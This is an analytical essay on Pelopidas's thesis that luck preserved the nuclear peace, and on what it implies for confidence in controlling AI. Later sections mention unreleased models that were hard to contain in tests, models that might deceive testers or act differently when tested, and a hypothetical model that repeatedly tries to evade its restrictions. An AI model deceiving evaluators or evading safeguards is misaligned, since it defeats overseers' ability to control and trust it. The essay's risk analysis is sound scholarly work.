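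According to the article, its thesis would survive evidence of private fear, because what matters is the version of the crisis that later generations inherit. That is a reasonable position, but if terrified letters would not count against the thesis, their absence can't count for much in its favour.

The comparison with the United States is a bigger problem, because Pelopidas finds overconfidence there too, even though the fear was intense. So people who felt the fear at the time can still become overconfident. Katzenstein, drawing on the psychologist James Blight, offers the explanation that people who live through terror and confusion tend to suppress them afterwards and remember the crisis as a series of decisions. His main example is McNamara, who by the 1992 meeting in Havana could no longer recover the fear he had felt thirty years earlier, although he had tears in his eyes when a television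 interviewer asked him about the crisis.

However, McNamara's case counts against the theory as much as for it. At the Havana meeting he had to grip the table when he heard how many Soviet troops and nuclear weapons had been in Cuba, and he put the probability that an American invasion would have led to nuclear war at 99 per cent. That figure is far too precise, but an overconfident man would not have given it. His estimate of the danger had risen even though his fear had faded, because he had learned something new. If other officials are like him, opening archives will do more to correct overconfidence than preserving the memory of fear will.

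Later evidence shows a wider silence in France. Three French newspapers never mentioned the possibility of nuclear accidents between 2001 and 2019, according to a study in the 2022 book described by Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who reviewed the book for Maguire and colleagues. Pelopidas also reports that he searched the contents of seven French-language social science journals and found no article since 1995 on the possibility of nuclear war. But he gives reasons for the silence that are unrelated to how people felt in 1962. A 2008 law restricts access to nuclear archives, and the think tanks that dominate the debate get almost all their money from the state bodies in charge of the weapons and the companies that make them. Analysts in that position have reason to sound confident, whatever their parents remember of the crisis. Pelopidas does not separate the effect of money and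 secrecy from the effect of a fearless memory, and it probably can't be done from the French case alone.

### Whether strategists believe what they write

Using texts as evidence depends on the assumption that authors believe what they confidently write. The sociologist Grégoire Mallard, the sharpest critic in the roundtable, gives reasons to doubt this. He compares nuclear doctrine to Greek myth, following the historian Paul Veyne, who argued that the Greeks did not believe their myths the way they believed everyday facts. Mallard suggests that perhaps nobody "believes" nuclear doctrine literally either. He would rather find out what the doctrine does for the people who repeat it than break it into separate claims and test each one, as Pelopidas does.

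Mallard was discussing the book as a whole, but his point applies directly to the luck argument. Evangelista reports that the French strategist Lucien Poirier thought any show of doubt about deterrence would help the adversary. A strategist who holds that view will write confidently even if he is privately worried, so his books are poor evidence that he was overconfident. They may still make students and future ministers overconfident, since those readers have only the books to go on. This helps Pelopidas, whose main worry is what later leaders inherit, but it means he needs evidence about readers as well as authors.

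Pelopidas replied that Mallard's questions about myth lay outside the scope of his book and that Mallard underestimated conflicts of interest in French research. He also wrote that all the reviewers had found his work on luck convincing, but only Evangelista and Heuser endorsed it. Heuser thought one "cannot but agree" that good luck had prevented catastrophes. The historian John Krige only repeated, without objecting, the book's statement that many officials have credited chance. Mallard did not assess the luck argument, and none of the reviews in the roundtable really tested it.

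### What the public expects

In June 2018 Pelopidas's team surveyed 7,000 people aged 18 to 50 in nine countries. 61.8 per cent expected a nuclear war to end humankind or civilisation, and only 11.4 per cent thought such a war would never happen.

The survey provides almost no evidence about experts, because it did not study them. Experts could be much more confident than the public, as Pelopidas suspects, or they could share the public's fears, and the results would be consistent with either. Expecting a war is also different from doubting that crises can be controlled, since a person may think that leaders could control a crisis perfectly well and that one of them will someday choose to start a war.

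Among the public at least, belief in the danger of nuclear war has outlasted memory of the missile crisis. The survey's respondents were all under 51 in 2018, so none of them was alive in 1962. Most still thought nuclear war would be a catastrophe, and only about one in nine thought it would never happen.

Other results depend heavily on how pollsters word the question. Evangelista cites French surveys in which 69 per cent said the country needed both nuclear and conventional forces, and another 8 per cent said nuclear weapons alone would do. Pelopidas's team asked instead whether it was acceptable for residents to be targets of a nuclear attack because of a national policy of deterrence. No more than 19 per cent in France or Britain agreed, even in part. In the roundtable with Maguire and colleagues, Heuser accepts that the usual polls use leading questions but observes that wording affects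 Pelopidas's polls too. She also notes that almost 55 per cent of the French respondents avoided answering because they felt they knew too little. With so many undecided, the results are better evidence that the French consensus is shallow than that the public opposes the weapons.

### Experiments on close calls

The most direct psychological evidence comes from outside nuclear studies. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people react to a disaster averted by chance. In one study, everyone read about the same questionable decisions by a manager on an unmanned space mission, but some read that the mission succeeded, some that it failed, and some that only luck had saved it. Participants rated the lucky manager about as well as the successful one, and much better than the one whose mission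 failed.

In another study, participants had to decide whether to drive a rover across Mars when a dust storm was likely, or to stop and wait. Everyone received the same odds that a storm would wreck the rover. Some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged, and they were much more willing to drive on. They generally accepted the stated odds, but felt less endangered by them.

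In 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin followed this with experiments about hurricanes and other hazards, and found that the effect depends on how people hear about the earlier escape. People took fewer precautions when they were told only that no harm had occurred, but became more careful when they were also told how close it had come, for instance that a tree had fallen nearby. This is the best support for the idea of memory without fear, because it shows that people can know about a close call and still become less careful if they hear only about the escape.

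These experiments support one part of Pelopidas's mechanism, that surviving a danger makes people feel safer. They do not show that the feeling passes through books and school lessons to people born decades later, or that it lasts in a government where advisers argue. The participants also had little to lose. A president who fears killing millions may be more careful than someone steering an imaginary rover, as Kennedy was despite being told of his military superiority.

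Another difference is that the rover players knew the odds, whereas nobody knows them in a nuclear crisis. When the odds are unknown, surviving is some evidence of safety. Suppose a leader thinks it equally likely that a crisis of this kind carries a 10 per cent or a 50 per cent chance of war, which averages 30 per cent. After one peaceful ending, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the safer case from 50 to about 64 per cent. The average chance of war falls to about 24 per cent, which is as far as surviving should lower his estimate. If he comes away thinking the chance is 1 per cent, he is overconfident, and a historian who shows him that the peace depended on a fighter running short of fuel gives him a reason to raise his estimate.

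## Applying the argument to confidence in managing AI risk

A company that has run a powerful AI system without disaster is in much the same position as a leader who has come through one nuclear crisis. The selected publications in Pelopidas's 2025 CV include nothing on AI, so this comparison is an inference from his work. His argument could apply to AI in two ways. Armed forces may bring AI into nuclear command, where it could replace the person who doubts the machine. Companies and governments may also become overconfident about advanced AI because nothing terrible has happened yet.

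### AI in nuclear command

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* looks at the Cuban missile crisis, Petrov's false alarm and Able Archer, a NATO exercise in autumn 1983 that alarmed some Soviet officials. It argues that in each case human judgment was better than the doctrine of the day, and that a machine's might not have been. It also warns against assuming that people will always show restraint. In Pelopidas's terms, automation would remove one source of luck, the officer who disobeys, but it would also remove the officer who panics. We can't tell from three famous cases which of the two is more common.

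AI could help start a nuclear war without controlling any weapon. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could do so by amplifying blind spots in people's thinking, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. Some of those leaders may already be overconfident. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* points out that many new nuclear powers have personalist rulers, whose biases face few institutional checks.

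A more accurate warning system can make nuclear accidents more likely if people trust it too much. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, people's trust in a technology often fails to match how well it works, so improved AI could make nuclear systems safer or could breed overconfidence that leads to accidents. Petrov doubted a warning system with a poor record. Suppose, using invented figures, that such a system raises ten false alarms a year and officers pass on one in a thousand. The leadership then gets a false warning about once a century. If a better system raises only one false alarm a year, but officers have come to trust it and pass on one in ten, the leadership gets a false warning about once a decade.

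A government might also remove the human on purpose. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Schelling's reasoning suggests that automating retaliation might do this, because an opponent is more likely to believe a threat if nobody can call off the retaliation. But then nobody could stop a launch triggered by a false alarm.

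### What a quiet record can show

One reason for confidence about advanced AI is that it has not yet caused a catastrophe. How good a reason this is depends on the length of the record. The formula already used for the nuclear peace, which assumes a constant and independent yearly chance, works for AI too:

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance of 80 years without one | Chance of 3 years without one |
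|---|---|---|
| 0.35% | 76% | 99% |
| 1% | 45% | 97% |
| 5% | 2% | 86% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 73% |

The world has gone about eighty years without a nuclear war. The statistician Nate Silver assumes a yearly chance of 0.35 per cent for a large one, which Katzenstein calls not unreasonable. The cryptographer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, puts it at around 1 per cent. The record is only about 1.7 times as likely at Silver's rate as at Hellman's, so it can't settle which of them is right. It is strong evidence against a yearly chance of 5 per cent.

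A three-year record is much weaker evidence. An AI industry with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year would still have a 73 per cent chance of going three years without one. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the true annual rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 10 per cent. Three years without a catastrophe should raise their probability for the lower rate from 50 to only 57 per cent. Raising it to 95 per cent would take about 31 years without a catastrophe.

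Even a low annual risk of nuclear war may be unacceptable. At 0.35 per cent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in two centuries is about even. Katzenstein calculates that if such a war killed a billion people, the risk would equate to an average of about 5 million deaths a year, although 0.35 per cent of a billion is 3.5 million. Either toll is enormous, yet most people would probably live out their lives without seeing the war.

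### Whether anyone can know the yearly figure

Pelopidas would distrust the first column of that table, because there is no record of AI catastrophes, or of nuclear wars, from which to estimate a rate. Hellman accepts that the rate varies. He thinks the worst month of 1962 probably accounted for more than 10 per cent of all the risk in the 66 years he considers, though it made up only 0.13 per cent of the time. He assumes a constant rate for the future only because nobody knows when the next such month will come.

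Independence is also doubtful. Nye (2022) writes in *Is Nuclear War Inevitable?* that the likelihood of nuclear war involves interdependent as well as independent probabilities. The same is likely true of AI. Companies that build models by similar methods may give them the same flaw, and one company's haste can push its rivals to hurry.

Hellman's best reply is that a record includes more evidence than the number of disasters. He compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. Every toss so far has come up tails, but in 1962 the coin teetered on its edge, which is some evidence of how it is weighted. His other example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal crash until July 2000 and by that measure was the safest plane in the world. But its tyres had failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures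 had pierced a fuel tank. In the crash, a tyre burst, the tank ruptured, the fuel caught fire and the plane came down. The first two steps had happened repeatedly, so an engineer could have seen the danger before the crash.

Hellman's nuclear estimates are less convincing because he bases them on a very small sample of two people. He suggests a chance of about 25 per cent that the submarine B-59 would have fired its torpedo, because one of the two officers in the dispute wanted to. He reasons similarly about a dispute at Pristina airport in Kosovo in 1999, when a British general refused an American general's order because he feared it would lead to fighting with Russian troops. Since one of the two generals thought the risk worth taking, Hellman gives a rough first estimate of 50 per cent that the British general would have agreed.

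But Hellman needs only a rough estimate. He would accept a yearly chance of nuclear war of one in 100 million. If the chance is 1 per cent, a child born today is more likely than not to see a nuclear war in their lifetime. We could distinguish those two risks even with an estimate that was wrong by a factor of ten. Pelopidas's argument is stronger against a legal limit of, say, one in a thousand, because an error of that size would determine whether a system passed.

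Some AI researchers want a figure of this kind. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a superintelligent AI. The name comes from an apocryphal story that the physicist Arthur Compton and his colleagues put the chance of the first nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere at less than three in 100,000. With a reliable constant, a government could forbid any system whose risk exceeded a fixed limit. But physicists could calculate whether a bomb would ignite the air because the answer depended on nuclear reactions. Control of a superintelligent AI would also depend on commercial rivalry, who was in charge, and kinds of failure that nobody had thought of.

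Asking experts doesn't remove the difficulty. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes an exercise in which participants ranked five scenarios by risk and estimated how often each hazard would arise and how much harm it would do. They disagreed about which scenarios were the most dangerous. The committee that wrote the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) did not try to say how large the risk of nuclear war was, which suggests that Pelopidas's doubts are not unusual.

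### Is anyone treating survival as proof of control?

The mistake Pelopidas describes also appears in writing about AI. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that disruptive technologies have always become governable through new norms and institutions. He includes nuclear weapons among his examples, writing that ordinary life went on "under governance mechanisms such as deterrence and treaties". This credits control with an outcome that luck may have helped produce. His list also has a survivability bias, because a civilisation that had failed to govern its weapons would not have survived to write one. Makrehchi's advice is still more cautious than his account of history, since he recommends independent audits, staged release and kill switches for the most dangerous uses of AI.

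In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of the company's two biology thresholds, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It based this judgement on tests of what people could do with the model's help, not on the absence of an attack. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use the same model under the name Fable, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

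Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes some of the results. In one exercise, no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without Mythos. But the model often misjudged how new an idea was, or cited research that was only loosely relevant.

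Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not crossed the threshold, but he complains that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have crossed it, and he doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. Publishing a number would resolve the first complaint but not the second, because someone might find a way round the model's weaknesses that the testers had not tried. A company that took a passed test as proof that no such way existed would be treating only what it had measured as possible. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic's procedure usually leads to good decisions, but this is hard to check from outcomes, since a bad decision followed by good luck looks the same as a good one.

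*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models that were hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest ones could be released safely. These employees treated trouble in tests as a warning instead of taking the lack of a disaster as evidence of control, much as people in the experiments on close calls became more careful when they heard how near the damage had come. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, so it would be a mistake to infer that a model is under control because it has not been released.

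The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed the same month, comes closest to what Pelopidas recommends. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents, and he has long wanted organisations to have reasons to disclose their failures. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (The Next Web, November 2026), the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The agreement's value will depend partly on what counts as serious. If signatories report only incidents that did harm, they will leave out AI's equivalents of the Goldsboro accident, in which no bomb exploded. Having few alerts could then create false confidence that the risk is under control, as the rarity of nuclear war does.

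### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

Many critics think the two technologies are too different for nuclear history to teach us much about AI. Nuclear weapons are one class of military technology, held by a few states. AI has uses across the economy, private companies develop much of it, outsiders find it hard to detect, and experts disagree about its dangers. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the political scientist Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and she concludes that the comparison is useful despite these differences. It supplies concepts for describing rivalry between states, helps identify approaches that are unlikely to work, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, none of which requires the two technologies to be closely alike.

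Her conclusion helps with only part of the luck argument. A clean record may be due to luck, and this point about evidence applies to aircraft and dams as well as nuclear weapons. But the amount of luck involved has to be established separately for each technology, so the Cuban missile crisis can't show how much there has been with AI.

The most hopeful difference from nuclear weapons is that AI systems fail often, and usually on a small scale. No government can practise surviving nuclear wars, but an AI company can study many minor failures and see whether its safeguards worked, much as Concorde's engineers had plenty of burst tyres to examine before the crash. Makrehchi proposes using this evidence to test whether AI is governable. It is if audits, incident reports and deliberate attempts to make models misbehave reliably reduce harm, but it may not be if harm grows faster than oversight.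 A company that passed this test would have evidence of control that did not depend on the absence of a catastrophe.

However, AI models keep changing. Concorde stayed much the same during the years its tyres were bursting before the crash. An AI company replaces its models within months, and a new model may be able to do things the old one couldn't, so a good safety record may not transfer. The pace of change may also be rising. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI has sped up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times and possibly by as much as three. Small failures may also be poor guides to large ones. Correcting a model that invents references teaches a company little about a model that could deceive its testers. Unlike a warhead, a model might also behave differently because engineers are testing it.

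AI also spreads more easily than nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon requires rare materials and large facilities, whereas anyone can copy a model cheaply once its weights, the numbers that training produces, are public. Makrehchi thinks arms-control treaties may be too slow to deal with this spread. Easy copying also limits what a good safety record can show, because one company's years of safe operation are not evidence of how a copy will behave when someone else runs it without the safeguards.

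Two of the studies Hatz reviews bear on overconfidence and secrecy. Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race and found that investing in safety can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. This resembles Pelopidas's worry that leaders who trust their controls will take more risks. Ding studied American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with Moscow and Beijing. When the technology was complex, sharing it risked revealing sensitive information, so it required a lot of trust. Companies that have promised to warn each other about AI incidents will probably face the same problem, since giving a useful warning may require explaining how the model works.

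### How much caution is enough

Even someone who accepts the luck argument may find that it gives little practical guidance. If any clean record could be due to luck, no record can justify relaxing, even for a harmless technology. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that resources are limited and that not every imaginable risk deserves them. An appeal to luck doesn't show policymakers how much money and political effort to spend on preventing a nuclear war, or which measures would do the most. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) argues that good forecasts could, in theory, show both.

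Pelopidas is open to this objection because he and Egeland make a similar one on the OUPblog against nuclear risk reduction. One alternative they offer, an ethic of restraint, is no more precise. An AI company could not use it to decide whether to delay a model by a month or by ten years, and could claim to be following it in either case.

The argument is more useful for deciding what evidence to ask for. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* judges dangers by their plausibility, which depends on both how likely the event seems and how much is known about it. On this approach, weak evidence of a danger is a reason to seek better evidence through independent assessments and incident reporting, not a reason to dismiss the danger. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) likewise applies methods from nuclear safety to managing the risks of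 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, without using probabilities.

Pelopidas's 2020 definition of luck suggests that investigators should look at whether safeguards or something else prevented harm. Suppose a company finds a hundred occasions on which a model under test tried to get round its restrictions and did no damage. If safeguards stopped 98 of the attempts, and the other two failed because a server happened to be down, the company has learned that its safeguards miss about one attempt in fifty. It could not have learned this just by counting harmless incidents. The company still has to decide whether one in fifty is acceptable, and for which models. That is partly a moral judgement, as it was when Hellman decided he could accept a yearly chance of one in 100 million.
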